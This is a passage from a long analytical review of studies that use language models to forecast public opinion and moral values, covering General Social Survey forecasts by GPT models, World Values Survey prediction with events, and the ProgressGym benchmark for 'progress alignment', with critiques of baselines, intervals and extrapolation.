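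However, he describes the 2022 and 2024 surveys as mainly web-based, which doesn't match NORC's documents. Wells, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs*, report that 46% of respondents in 2022 answered on the web and 44% face to face. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, the 2024 survey repeated the 2022 design. Acceptance fell from 62% in 2021 to 61% in 2022 and 55% in 2024, so most of the fall came between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, which used the same method.

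The method may instead have exaggerated the peak. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024 and finds that on 70% of them, the face-to-face and telephone answers were closer to the 2016 to 2018 results than the web answers were. Wells and colleagues also found that people who responded when first invited to answer on the web were more likely to have a college degree than those who responded when first offered an interview. Weighting can correct for this, but Ghenis's percentages for 2018, 2021 and 2022 match an unweighted count of the answers listed in *homosex*, a page of raw totals for the question. The rise from 57% in 2018 to 62% in 2021 may therefore be partly due to who answered and how. If so, the true fall was smaller than seven points, and GPT-4o started from a misleading figure.

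NORC advises researchers to treat any departure since 2021 from older trends as possibly due to its changes of method. But Gallup's results make it unlikely that those changes explain the whole departure. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts moral acceptance of gay or lesbian relations at 62% in May 2026, nine points lower than in 2022. Gallup interviewed people by telephone, as FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) notes, so NORC's move to the web cannot have affected Gallup's figures. Acceptance fell by 21 points to 35% among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats.

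### Staying near the present and extending a trend

On marijuana legalisation, the only question in both tests, the two models erred in opposite directions. GPT-3.5 predicted that 60% would support it in 2024 and GPT-4o predicted 73%, while the survey found about 68%. The models also had different starting dates, so these results do not prove that GPT-3.5 always predicts too little change or that GPT-4o always predicts too much.

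A small predicted change can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks support for something has a 60% chance of rising by ten points and a 40% chance of falling by ten. The average is a rise of two points, although the forecaster expects a large change in one direction or the other. GPT-3.5's small movements might reflect uncertainty of that kind. But a forecaster that uncertain should give wide intervals. Ghenis reports that the 90% intervals from the models and the statistical methods contained the right answer only about 40 to 50% of the time.

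No simple correction fixes both errors. GPT-3.5 predicted less than half of the real movement, but doubling all of its predicted changes would raise its mean error from 6.4 points to 6.5. This would improve the forecasts for abortion and race spending, but it would also put the share of Americans who want more health spending at 100%. Doubling GPT-4o's predicted change for same-sex relations would produce 76%, even further from the truth. To correct the forecasts, a user would have to know beforehand which trends will continue, which is most of what they need a forecast for.

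GPT-3.5's error comes closer to supporting the charge of circularity, that the model repeats present opinion. GPT-4o avoided that charge by extrapolating, but its answer was less accurate than simply repeating the 2021 survey would have been.

### Forecasts for 2050 and 2100

Ghenis also had GPT-4o predict much further ahead. To set the intervals for these predictions, he compared the model's forecasts for 2024 with the survey's results on 17 questions. Only 59% of the results fell within the model's 80% intervals, so he made the intervals 21% wider. These are some of the adjusted forecasts, with 80% intervals in brackets.

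| Answer | 2024 survey | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations are not wrong | 55% | 66% (57–75) | 75% (64–86) | 80% (69–91) |
| Marijuana should be legal | 68% | 72% (57–87) | 80% (57–103) | 80% (57–103) |
| Allow abortion for any reason | 60% | 60% (51–69) | 60% (42–78) | 60% (37–83) |
| Oppose the death penalty | 40% | 42% (33–51) | 45% (34–56) | 55% (32–78) |
| Other people can be trusted | 25% | 28% (21–35) | 27% (18–36) | 27% (18–36) |

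The range for marijuana extends to an impossible 103%, which shows that he widened the intervals mechanically. More seriously, for five of the seven questions he forecasts, the interval for 2100 is no wider than the one for 2050, though uncertainty should keep growing over those 50 years. He based the adjustment on a test of forecasts three years ahead, which doesn't show how wide an interval should be after 26 or 76 years.

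The 2024 age figures provide a rough check on the forecast for same-sex relations. If people never changed their minds and every new generation were as accepting as today's 18- to 29-year-olds, acceptance would rise towards 69% as older people died, then stop. It can reach 75% by 2050 only if many living people become more accepting or new generations are more accepting than this one. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the same survey, estimates that opposition fell by almost 50 points in the 30 years after 1990, partly because new generations were more accepting and partly because people changed their minds. It also finds that opposition has increased a little since 2020.

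The next survey will be the first real test of the forecast. NORC planned to collect answers from April to November 2026, according to Cal State Fullerton's *Sociology Professor to Add Questions to 2026 General Social Survey* (2026), and expects to release the data in 2027. The US National Science Foundation has also planned for a survey in 2028. If acceptance of same-sex relations rose steadily from 55% in 2024 to the predicted 66% in 2030, it would be about 59% in 2026 and 62% in 2028. Another result near 55% would count against the forecast, though not decisively, because the 2030 interval goes down to 57%.

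The survey's method will change again in 2026, when everyone will be offered the web questionnaire first, according to the grant summary on HigherGov, a site that tracks American government awards. A rise or fall of a few points could again come from the new method rather than a change in attitudes. Gallup's annual figures would help to tell which, and so far they show no recovery.

It will be decades before these surveys can test the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. Ghenis suggests using older models, such as GPT-2, to predict survey results from after their training. That would extend the forecast period tested by a few years. Testing forecasts 25 years or more ahead would require historically bounded models.

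### Forecast values as a target for AI

Ghenis argues for using forecasts in AI alignment because values change. One common alignment method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and another gives it written principles. He argues that both treat the values of one period as fixed. If forecasters could predict how values will change, developers could take that into account. They could also check the forecasts against real surveys, which is impossible with philosophical theories about ideal values.

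His book chapter *Simulating Values* sets out the proposal in four steps. Researchers would train models on old surveys, test whether the models predict later ones, project what humanity would value after long reflection and without scarcity, and use that projection as a target for AI. The target would be a range of value systems, each with its share of the population, so that an AI system could look for actions acceptable to many of them.

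The second and third steps do not fit together. A survey can check a forecast for 2024, but not a claim about what people would think after a century of reflection in a society without scarcity or political manipulation. So the proposal stops being testable when the forecast becomes a target. This problem appears in how the preprint handles the 2024 reversal. Its discussion treats the fall as short-term noise that an alignment target should ignore, while its conclusion says that nobody knows yet whether the fall is temporary. If even a lasting reversal can always count as noise, accurate survey forecasts do little to constrain the target.

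Ghenis uses income to connect the surveys with a world of abundance. In 2024, 43% of the poorest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 67% of the richest quarter. He suggests that attitudes might shift in the same direction if AI made everyone rich, though he acknowledges that education and other differences may explain the gap. Another reason for doubt is that American output per person rose by more than a third between 1973 and 1990, while acceptance rose only from 11% to 13%. Even if income explained the whole gap and everyone came to answer like today's richest quarter, acceptance would be 67%, below the 75% forecast for 2050.

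Developers who used GPT-3.5's forecast from 2010 as their target would have expected 46% support for abortion for any reason in 2024, but the actual figure was 60%. Those who used GPT-4o's forecast from 2021 would have expected far more acceptance of same-sex relations than there was. On that question, the values people held at the time of the forecast, which Ghenis wants to improve on as a target, were a better guide to 2024 than the forecast was.

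He calls his results cautionary and holds that a prediction has no moral authority of its own, however accurate it is. He wants to prohibit using forecasts to override what people now say they want, unless those people have democratically agreed to it. Within those limits, forecasts become one more piece of evidence in a public debate, which is a much safer role and requires less accuracy. He leaves open how to combine conflicting values into one target, for example by voting or averaging.

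### Forecasting a percentage and playing a person

In these tests, GPT-4o answered as a social scientist, not as an American of 2024, and estimated how many Americans would give a certain answer. This method is close to the outside-expert approach that Anthis and colleagues recommend. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) call it estimation in *Emulate or Estimate?* and contrast it with emulation, in which a model answers as one person after another and researchers count the answers.

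They tried both methods on 59 economic questions from a 2019 survey, using three pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which only continues text, and a version that its developers had trained further as an assistant. The researchers measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real survey. The assistant version of the larger of two Olmo models had an average error of 0.185 when it estimated percentages and 0.427 when it played respondents. The base version had errors of 0.223 and 0.274. Assuming that every option was equally popular gave an error of 0.271, much lower than the assistant's when it played respondents. In that role, the assistant versions also exaggerated differences between groups to about twice their real size.

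Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same gap in GPT-4o, the model in Ghenis's second test. On 100 opinion questions, asking the model once for the whole distribution gave an error of 0.22, while adding up the answers of 100 personas gave an error of 0.46. The persona method had the larger error because a persona tends to repeat itself. When the researchers asked the same persona a question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases.

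Repeating the likelier answer hides how divided opinion is. If 100 personas should each approve of something with a probability of 55%, but the model always produces the likelier answer, all 100 will approve, just as they would if the probability were 95%. An interview with a farmer from 2050 has the same weakness, since he could give the same answer in a narrowly divided country and a nearly unanimous one. A ministry that wants to know how many people will object to a policy should ask for a percentage, which it can later check.

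But a percentage doesn't explain people's reasons, and someone has to have written the question first, so the novelty claim still applies to these forecasts. Old questions can also lose their importance. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) trained a model on individual answers to the General Social Survey and used it to fill in years when NORC had not asked a question. One example is a question about busing Black and white children to integrate schools, which was fiercely disputed in the 1970s. The survey later dropped the question. A model can predict what percentage of Americans would favour busing in 2050, but the number would be of little use if hardly anyone still cared about the issue.

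## Predicting World Values Survey answers from earlier waves and known events

When GPT-4o forecast American attitudes for 2024, its prompt contained old survey results but no news. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how groups of Chinese and American people would answer the seventh wave of the World Values Survey from each group's sixth-wave answers and events in the years between. The models scored high, but Pi and colleagues did not check whether repeating the sixth-wave answers would have scored as well.

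### How the method works

Pi and colleagues used three waves of the survey, from 2007, 2012 and 2018 in China and from 2006, 2011 and 2017 in the United States. Each wave had different respondents, so they followed groups instead of individuals. They sorted respondents by sex, three age bands, three levels of education and three of income. After dropping combinations with few members, they had 28 Chinese groups and 23 American ones. For each group and question, they kept only the most common answer.

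The persona prompt told the model, for example, that it was a woman aged 45 to 59 with higher education and a medium income, living in the United States in 2017. It gave the question, the options and her group's answer in 2011, then asked for the answer in 2017. This mixes playing a person with forecasting one. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 101 questions from the same survey, without varying the year. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a given country would answer brought its answers 0.073 closer to the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking it to be that person brought them 0.031 closer. Two of the other three models also did better when asked to predict, and the third did equally well either way.

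Pi and colleagues took five publicly downloadable models and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, to predict sixth-wave answers from fifth-wave answers. They then tested how well the models predicted seventh-wave answers from sixth-wave answers. The fine-tuning therefore included no seventh-wave answers, as a backtest requires.

To supply the news, Pi and colleagues collected 595 events for the United States, from the Pew Research Center, and 1,107 for China, from Wikipedia and two Chinese news organisations. The survey's questions fall under ten themes, such as security or religious values. A separate program turned each theme's name and each event into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings got similar vectors. It measured the similarity of a theme v and an event e by

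sim(v, e) = v·e / (|v| |e|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A language model then wrote up to 80 words on how the three most similar events might have affected the group's answer, and this text went into the prompt. As a result, every question under a theme gets the same three events. A question about trusting strangers and one about belonging to a charity, for example, would share their news.

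Pi and colleagues call a question "seen" if it appeared in all three waves and so was used in fine-tuning. There were 98 of these for China and 111 for the United States. Another 31 questions for China and 42 for the United States were "unseen", because they appeared only in the last two waves and were not used in fine-tuning. But even for these, the prompt included the group's sixth-wave answer. An issue that first arises in 2040 would have no earlier answer to include.

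### What the scores show

Multiple-choice answers counted as right or wrong, while answers on a scale of 1 to 10 earned partial credit for being close. So the overall scores, out of 100, are not quite percentages of correct answers. The first three columns below are averages over the five models.

| Questions | Persona only, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, with previous answer | Fine-tuned, with previous answer and events | Best single model |
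|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, seen | 50.9 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| China, unseen | 56.6 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 86.8 |
| United States, seen | 53.1 | 71.4 | 76.5 | 80.2 |
| United States, unseen | 52.2 | 66.4 | 72.1 | 77.3 |

The largest gains from fine-tuning were on the Chinese questions, where the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 46.47 to 77.35 on seen questions and from 45.78 to 79.75 on unseen ones. Pi and colleagues report these gains as 30.88% and 33.97%, but they are differences in percentage points. Llama sometimes refused to answer before fine-tuning, so part of its improvement may come from answering more often.

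For some models, the previous answer alone produced most of the gain. On the unseen Chinese questions, Qwen3-14B scored 69.1 with only the persona. Adding the sixth-wave answer, without fine-tuning or events, raised the score to 81.1, and the full method raised it to 83.4. GLM4-9B gained little from the previous answer alone, rising from 57.7 to 61.5, but fine-tuning without events raised its score to 84.4. The fine-tuning may mainly have taught it to repeat the answer it was given, which is usually a good guess.

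### The missing persistence forecast

A persistence forecast would predict that each group's seventh-wave answer is the same as its sixth. Pi and colleagues compare their method with models that lack the events, or both the events and the previous answer, but not with this forecast. Without that comparison, a score of 80 could mean that the models predicted change well or that most answers stayed the same.

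Data from Saha and colleagues suggest that copying the earlier answer could do well. Among their pairs of national survey results, the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of pairs where opinion had noticeably shifted and 91.5% of pairs where it was stable. Across all 10,360 pairs, copying would be right about 74% of the time. Many of those pairs span far more than six years, which should make copying harder than in Pi and colleagues' test, but the most common answer is less steady in a small group than in a whole country. A method that predicts no change could easily match the scores in the table.

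Saha and colleagues also found that the answer a model gave when no year was named was approximately right for both years more often than the answers it gave when the years were named. The exception was questions on which opinion had changed a lot, which an average over all questions can hide because large changes are much less common.

Scoring the answers that changed separately would solve the problem. If s is the share of answers that stayed the same, a is the model's accuracy on those, and b is its accuracy on the answers that changed, then

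overall accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

Suppose 80% of answers stayed the same and a model is right 82% of the time. It might have got all the unchanged answers and 10% of the changed ones right, or 90% of the unchanged answers and half of the changed ones. The second model would be much more useful to someone asking about the future. Copying the earlier answers always gives b = 0. Pi and colleagues say they are releasing their dataset, so anyone who has it could calculate these figures without running a model.

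### Majority answers from a handful of people

Reducing each group to its most common answer also hides changes of opinion. Saha and colleagues report that the share of people in Bangladesh who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. A model that repeated that answer would get a perfect score despite missing the change.

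In small groups, the majority answer can also change when opinion has not. Pi and colleagues find that the American group whose answers changed most was women aged 18 to 44 with a middle level of education and a high income. The survey reached only seven of them in the sixth wave and 18 in the seventh. Suppose 60% of all such women prefer one of two answers and none changes her mind. Random samples of seven and 18 would still produce different majority answers about 37% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. The Chinese group that changed most, men of the same ages with a middle level of education and a medium income, is better evidence because it had 217 members in the sixth wave and 129 in the seventh.

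Pi and colleagues conclude that American groups are more volatile than Chinese ones and that younger groups in both countries are more sensitive to change. The difference between the countries may partly reflect sample size. Eight of the 23 American groups had fewer than 30 members in at least one of the last two waves, compared with five of the 28 Chinese groups.

They also argue that events affect Americans more, because the models lost more accuracy on American groups when event information was removed. All five models showed this pattern on unseen questions, but on seen questions both Qwen models lost more accuracy on the Chinese groups. Among the fine-tuned models, adding events raised the average score on seen questions by 15.3 points for China and 5.1 for the United States. How much a model's accuracy depends on event information is also weak evidence of how strongly events affect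 people.

### Events that had already happened

This tests explanation more than foresight, because Pi and colleagues already knew what had happened between the waves. They chose major events of kinds that earlier research had linked to public opinion. Someone consulting simulated people of 2050 can't do the same, because the events between now and then haven't happened yet.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of people will support a policy if there is a banking crisis and 40% if there is not, and that the chance of a crisis is one in four. A forecaster who knows whether the crisis happened can predict the figure exactly. One who doesn't know might predict the average, 47.5%, which is 22.5 points too low after a crisis and 7.5 points too high otherwise. The average error is 11.25 points, even though this forecaster knows exactly how a crisis affects opinion. Testing a method only with known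 events doesn't measure that error.

The models may also have drawn on information that wasn't in the prompt. All five came out in 2024 or later, years after the seventh wave's interviews in China and the United States. Their training text could include published survey results, and it probably includes a great deal of commentary on how the events of 2016 changed opinion. A model can draw on that commentary when it writes 80 words on the likely effects of those events. The low scores with only a persona show that the models could not easily reproduce the survey's results from training, but leakage through the commentary is still possible.

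Pi and colleagues also tested what happens when the events are badly chosen. These results are for seen questions, without fine-tuning.

| Information in the prompt | China (Qwen3-14B) | United States (GLM4-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 59.8 | 54.1 |
| Persona and previous answer | 67.3 | 58.0 |
| The same, with three events matched by theme | 72.2 | 60.9 |
| The same, with three events matched directly to the question | 58.2 | 46.5 |
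| The same, with three random events | 49.6 | 43.9 |

Giving the models random events made their predictions much worse than giving them no events. Instead of ignoring the irrelevant news, the models changed answers that should have stayed the same. A simulated farmer in a scenario for 2050 may likewise react to whatever the scenario mentions, whether or not it would matter to real farmers, and the reaction will look like a change in values.

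The next wave of the survey offers a fairer test. It began in January 2024 (Center for Political Studies, *World Values Survey*) and is expected to finish by the end of 2028 (Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, *Tracking the Pulse of the People*). Saha and colleagues noted in October 2026 that its results were not yet out. Before the release, researchers could publish predictions from models whose training ended before the interviews. They could make these predictions with and without information about events since the last wave, to measure how much knowing the events helps.

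### Whether simulated answers move with time at all

Two other studies gave models a date, or asked them repeatedly as time passed, without choosing relevant events for them. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) used eight annual surveys of people who work in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The surveys ran from 2017 to 2025, with none in 2020. For each year, seven models each estimated ten times what percentage of practitioners would choose each answer.

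A model's ten runs agreed closely with one another, but its estimates were far from the real results in every year. The estimates were no more accurate for surveys from before the models' training cutoffs, which suggests that the models had not memorised the results. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the answers are largely insensitive to time.

Their main measure doesn't prove this on its own, because it tracks how far the estimates are from each year's survey, not how much they change between years. Suppose the share of centres using some tool rises from 40% to 60%. A model that answers 60% and then 80% captures the whole rise but is wrong by 20 points both times, while a model that answers 50% both times captures none of it and is wrong by only 10. They also observed that the models' answers stayed much the same while the practitioners' answers changed, which is better evidence.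 Comparing each model's answers directly from one year to the next would settle the question.

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, studied a much shorter period. They used answers that researchers had collected from language models almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The models had to predict what percentage of voters would say in the exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of each candidate. Parikh and colleagues compared the answers from nine model set-ups with five polls from July to October.

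All nine models overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, by 10 to 40%. The median prediction was about 60%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well above 80%, while polls showed opinion almost evenly divided. Errors for Donald Trump were mostly 5 to 10%, and were too high or too low depending on the poll. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models, was among the most accurate on Harris, so more recent training did not guarantee a better answer.

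Many models repeated the same figure for Harris for days before changing it, and GPT-4o never changed its figure for Trump. This can be reasonable, because the question was always about the same November exit poll, and a forecaster with no new information should give the same answer each day. Models with internet access had new information and changed their answers more often, but they were not consistently more accurate, because they also had to predict which news would change voters' minds and by how much.

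### What a model would need to know about 2050

The model would need information about what happened between now and 2050 for a simulated person from that year to differ from people today for the right reasons. The scenario behind the European Parliament's simulated farmer described the world of 2050 but included little about how rural life had changed in the years before. A better scenario would include the droughts, farm subsidies and prices he had lived through, but not people's opinions of them.

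The model would also need the right starting point. Pi and colleagues gave it the earlier answer of the same age band, so a prediction for people aged 45 to 59 in 2017 started from the answer of people who were that age in 2011. Most of the people in the band were the same after six years, but none would be after 25. For people aged 45 to 59 in 2050, a better starting point would be their own generation's answer from 2025, when they were 20 to 34.

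Then the model would need evidence of how strongly such events change opinion. Fine-tuning on past waves is a reasonable way to provide it, but a single interval between waves in two countries contains very few major events. Researchers could check what the model has learned by adding irrelevant events, which should not change the answers, and by reversing relevant ones, which should. If subsidies rise in one version of the scenario and end in another, the farmer's views on subsidies should differ between the two versions more than his views on religion do.

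Nobody knows which events will happen, so to make a forecast, researchers would have to simulate answers under many scenarios and weight each by its probability, which they would mostly have to guess. A planner may learn more from the results for individual scenarios, such as how farmers' priorities would change if subsidies ended. Some of these events will happen before 2050, and surveys can then show whether opinion moved as the model predicted.

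## Learning the direction of moral change from nine centuries of text

Pi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a single interval between survey waves, while Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used nine centuries of text in *ProgressGym*. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes. An assistant trained on English opinion in 1700, for example, would probably have defended the slave trade to everyone who consulted it. They propose "progress alignment", which trains an AI system on how moral opinion has changed so that the system's values can keep changing. If this worked, a simulated person from 2050 could differ from people today in a direction learned from history.

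### Century models built on a modern one

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 from the Internet Archive, Project Gutenberg, Early English Books Online and the Pile of Law, a large set of legal and administrative documents. More than 99.9% of the documents are in English. Based on the reported document counts and average lengths, the Pile of Law supplies about 69% of the characters, so the models of recent centuries probably learned about values largely from legal writing.

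Old text is full of scanning errors. The team removed about 15% of the characters with simple rules, then had Mistral-7B, a small modern model, clean the rest. Its instructions included translating old English and other languages into modern English, which can change the meaning. A 1491 guide to dying now begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die". The original seems to have said "any of likelihood", meaning anyone who is likely to die. Another sample is dated 1269 but opens with a modern transcriber's note about italics.

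The century models start from Llama 3, which Meta trained mostly on recent text. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, the researchers further trained an 8-billion-parameter version and a 70-billion-parameter version on that century's text, which made 18 models. They then used about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had picked as timeless and free of value judgements to teach the models to answer questions.

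So every century model began with modern knowledge, and Underwood and colleagues' work on anachronism gives reason to doubt that further training removes it. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Beck and Köllner, who trained a German model from scratch on text going back to the year 750 because further training of a modern model works poorly for text that old.

In a published exchange about how God relates to the king, the larger 13th-century model's answer was that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king appointed by God. The 21st-century model's answer was that it depends on culture and religion. The difference is in the right direction, but a subject of Henry III would hardly have given a detached description of monarchies in general.

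Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. On basic moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty, the models of all nine centuries gave similar answers. The researchers suggest that these parts of morality have been fairly stable. The answers may also be similar because all nine models are copies of Llama 3 and still have a lot in common after further training. Only models trained from scratch on each century's text could distinguish between these explanations. The team later trained a second set of century models to capture the past better.

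### Moral change as a decision process

The formal setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts on something it cannot see directly. A doctor who treats an infection while seeing only the symptoms is in a similar position. The process has six elements.

| Element | Meaning in ProgressGym |
|---|---|
| States (S) | The values people may hold, represented by a century model |
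| Actions (A) | The questions or requests that the AI system can put to that model |
| Transition function (T) | How values change from one century to the next, and whether the AI system affects them |
| Observations (Ω) | The answers that the century model can give |
| Observation probabilities (O) | How likely each answer is, given the values and the question |
| Utility (U) | The score for the whole run |

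Each step lasts a century, so a run has at most nine steps. Steps this long are coarse for studying 2050, which is only a quarter of a century away.

To compare values, the researchers turn each model's answers into a vector of 19 numbers. They started with 1,868 questions from existing questionnaires and had a language model write variations, bringing the total to 5,104. The 19 dimensions cover moral rules such as not deceiving people, concerns such as loyalty and purity, and four worldviews: traditional, modern, postmodern and integrated. For most dimensions, the number reflects how readily the model chooses one kind of answer over another.

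These are present-day categories. The worldview questionnaire comes from research in the Netherlands and the United States published in 2016, and one of its categories, postmodernist, does not fit anyone living in 1250. The team used GPT-4 to remove questions that need knowledge of a particular period, but one of the team's examples still concerns a student who has missed a graded assignment. In the appendix, the researchers define one answer to each question as "progressively-inclined" and measure how often a model prefers it. They describe their approach as strictly value-neutral because the algorithms extend whatever trend the data contain. That is true of the algorithms, but people still chose which differences to measure.

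### The three tasks

In the following task, the AI system queries each century model for its preferences and updates itself to match. Its score, out of a maximum of 8, is the sum of its cosine similarities to the century models. Pi and colleagues also used cosine similarity to match events to themes.

Cosine similarity tends to be high here even when populations disagree, because the vectors consist mostly of probabilities, which can't be negative. Suppose one population picks the first option 60% of the time on one question and 40% of the time on another, while a second population does the reverse. They prefer different options on both questions, but their similarity is 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92. Interpreting a score requires knowing what an AI system that never updated would get, and the published results don't include that score.

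The prediction task uses the same information but rewards closeness to later values. For each century, the scoring rule takes the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. With three centuries, similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in date order score 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. The reverse order scores 2.7, because 0.9 counts for all three centuries. A perfect score over the whole run is 45.

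Under this rule, an AI system that held the 21st-century model's values from the start would get full marks in every round, including the 13th-century one, without predicting anything. Because the benchmark counts movement towards the present as progress, a system can also do well if it retains traces of modern training. A system forecasting 2050 would have no known endpoint to move towards.

In the interaction task, the AI system also influences people. At each step, the researchers fine-tune a simulated human population first on the answers of the next century's model, which represents the ordinary course of history, and then on the AI system's answers. They score the simulated people instead of the system, using the same rule as for prediction.

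### Extending a trend

The simplest algorithm, which Qiu and colleagues call lifelong alignment, trains the AI system on the latest century's preferences at every step. This amounts to a persistence forecast, which assumes that preferences will stay the same. The extrapolative algorithms instead estimate what people will prefer later and train the system on those estimates.

First-order extrapolation draws a straight line through the last two measurements. Second-order extrapolation fits a curve, a quadratic, through the last three. If yₙ is the latest measurement, the estimates for the next century are

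first order: 2yₙ − yₙ₋₁

second order: 3yₙ − 3yₙ₋₁ + yₙ₋₂.

Suppose the share of people who reject some practice was 20%, then 30%, then 50% in three successive centuries.

| Method | Next century | The century after |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50% | 50% |
| First order | 2 × 50 − 30 = 70% | 90% |
| Second order | 3 × 50 − 3 × 30 + 20 = 80% | 120% |

The quadratic reflects that the rise from 30% to 50% was faster than the one before, but its predictions soon exceed 100%. If the true figure for the next century were 45%, persistence would miss by 5 points, the straight line by 25 and the quadratic by 35. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake when it extrapolated a trend in American attitudes that had already stopped.

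The algorithms extrapolate from marks of +1 or −1 rather than from percentages. Each mark records which of two answers to a question a century's model preferred. A result of 3 means training on that preference three times, and the limit is five. If people chose one answer (−1), switched to the other a century later (+1) and have kept to it since (+1), first-order extrapolation gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same answer as today. Second-order extrapolation gives −1 for the next century and −5 for the one after, which means it predicts that people will return to the answer they abandoned.

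### How the algorithms scored

Qiu and colleagues tested first-order extrapolation one century ahead and second-order extrapolation two centuries ahead, using only the smaller models. They combined each algorithm with two common ways of training on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the AI system to score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model. Where the team ran two variants, one building on the previous century's system and one starting afresh each time, the table shows the better score.

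| Task and perfect score | Training | Lifelong | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following (8) | RLHF | 4.28 | 6.24 | 6.75 |
| Following (8) | DPO | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predicting (45) | RLHF | 23.25 | 27.16 | 29.49 |
| Predicting (45) | DPO | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Interacting (45) | RLHF | 38.65 | Failed | Failed |
| Interacting (45) | DPO | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

Lifelong alignment, which does not predict, got the best score for prediction. With DPO, it beat second-order extrapolation by 1.6 points, and scores on both following and predicting fell as extrapolation increased.

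With RLHF, second-order extrapolation was 6.2 points ahead on prediction, but foresight may explain little of that lead. Repeated training sometimes left a system unable to answer questions at all, and those rounds scored zero. One variant of first-order extrapolation with RLHF scored only 0.58 out of 8 on following. The second-order method also beat lifelong alignment with RLHF on following, where looking ahead should not help, and the researchers attribute this to its greater stability.

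The strongest result for extrapolation is on the interaction task, where second-order extrapolation with DPO beat lifelong alignment with DPO by 2.3 points, but lifelong alignment with RLHF by only 0.3. The researchers published one score for each setting, with no estimate of how much scores would vary between runs, and they call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

It is also unclear which rule the extrapolative algorithms used. The formulas above follow a theorem in the appendix, but the main text gives a different rule. It sets the change between successive values to zero for the first-order method and the change in that change to zero for the second-order method. Taken literally, this makes first-order extrapolation identical to persistence and second-order extrapolation a straight line. The DPO scores for lifelong alignment and first-order extrapolation are within about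 1% of each other on all three tasks, as expected if the experiments used the main text's rule. In that case, the strange return to abandoned answers would not have occurred, but the experiments would not have tested a quadratic either.

### How far this breaks the circle

Extrapolation can produce answers found nowhere in the latest century's text, so the method is not designed simply to repeat that text. Whether the difference reflects a real change in values depends on whose views the text records. For most of the nine centuries, few people could write, and fewer left writing that survived. Suppose 5% of people can write, and 80% of them support a strict rule about marriage, compared with 40% of everyone else. Support estimated from the surviving text would be 80%. If everyone later learns to write and nobody changes their mind, the estimate will fall to 42%, and an extrapolative algorithm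 will predict a further decline even though support never changed.

A change of sources can have the same effect. Qiu and colleagues measured how religious their texts were by having GPT-4 score a sample and training a smaller model to score the rest. The scores peaked in the 16th century and fell sharply after the 17th, which fits the Reformation and the Enlightenment. A collection with many sermons from early printers and many contracts from modern law firms would show the same pattern. The researchers recognise that the mix of sources and cultures changes over time and suggest weighting the texts to correct for it. This can reduce the share of contracts but can't recover the opinions of people who left no writing.

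Nine time points also allow very few tests. A second-order forecast two centuries ahead needs three centuries of data, plus data from the forecast century to check it against, so the series allows only five such forecasts, and they overlap. The team notes that there is only one human history to learn from and suggests creating realistic synthetic histories. Creating those would require a theory of how values change, which is what a forecaster is trying to learn.

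A model that reproduces only a general drift in opinion can appear to know about particular changes. Daryani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the order of the changes that each model described for a country. If a model captures when opinion moved, shuffling should worsen its match with the real surveys. The match clearly worsened for Gemini 3.6 Flash and barely worsened for Claude Opus 4.8, but it did not worsen for GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.6-Plus, although Qwen described the largest changes of the four. The same test would suit ProgressGym. If an extrapolative algorithm scored as well after training on the centuries in a random order, it would have learned nothing about direction.

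The novelty claim, that a model cannot supply ideas nobody has had yet, remains almost entirely unanswered. An algorithm that extrapolates 19 numbers can predict that each will rise or fall, but it cannot add a twentieth. Qiu and colleagues call the emergence of new concepts a foundational challenge and think such concepts have been a primary force in moral progress. They suggest having AI systems reason about moral philosophy as well as extrapolate. In the slides for PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym*, the team combines learning from history, which it considers more objective, with reflection, which it considers more powerful, but still lists producing new moral concepts as an open problem.

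The researchers argue that extrapolation stops an AI system from freezing people's values, because the system always works from what those values would have been without it. This is true only while the data come from people the system has not influenced. Once people have talked to it for a century, their preferences will reflect its influence, and the next extrapolation will extend that influence too.

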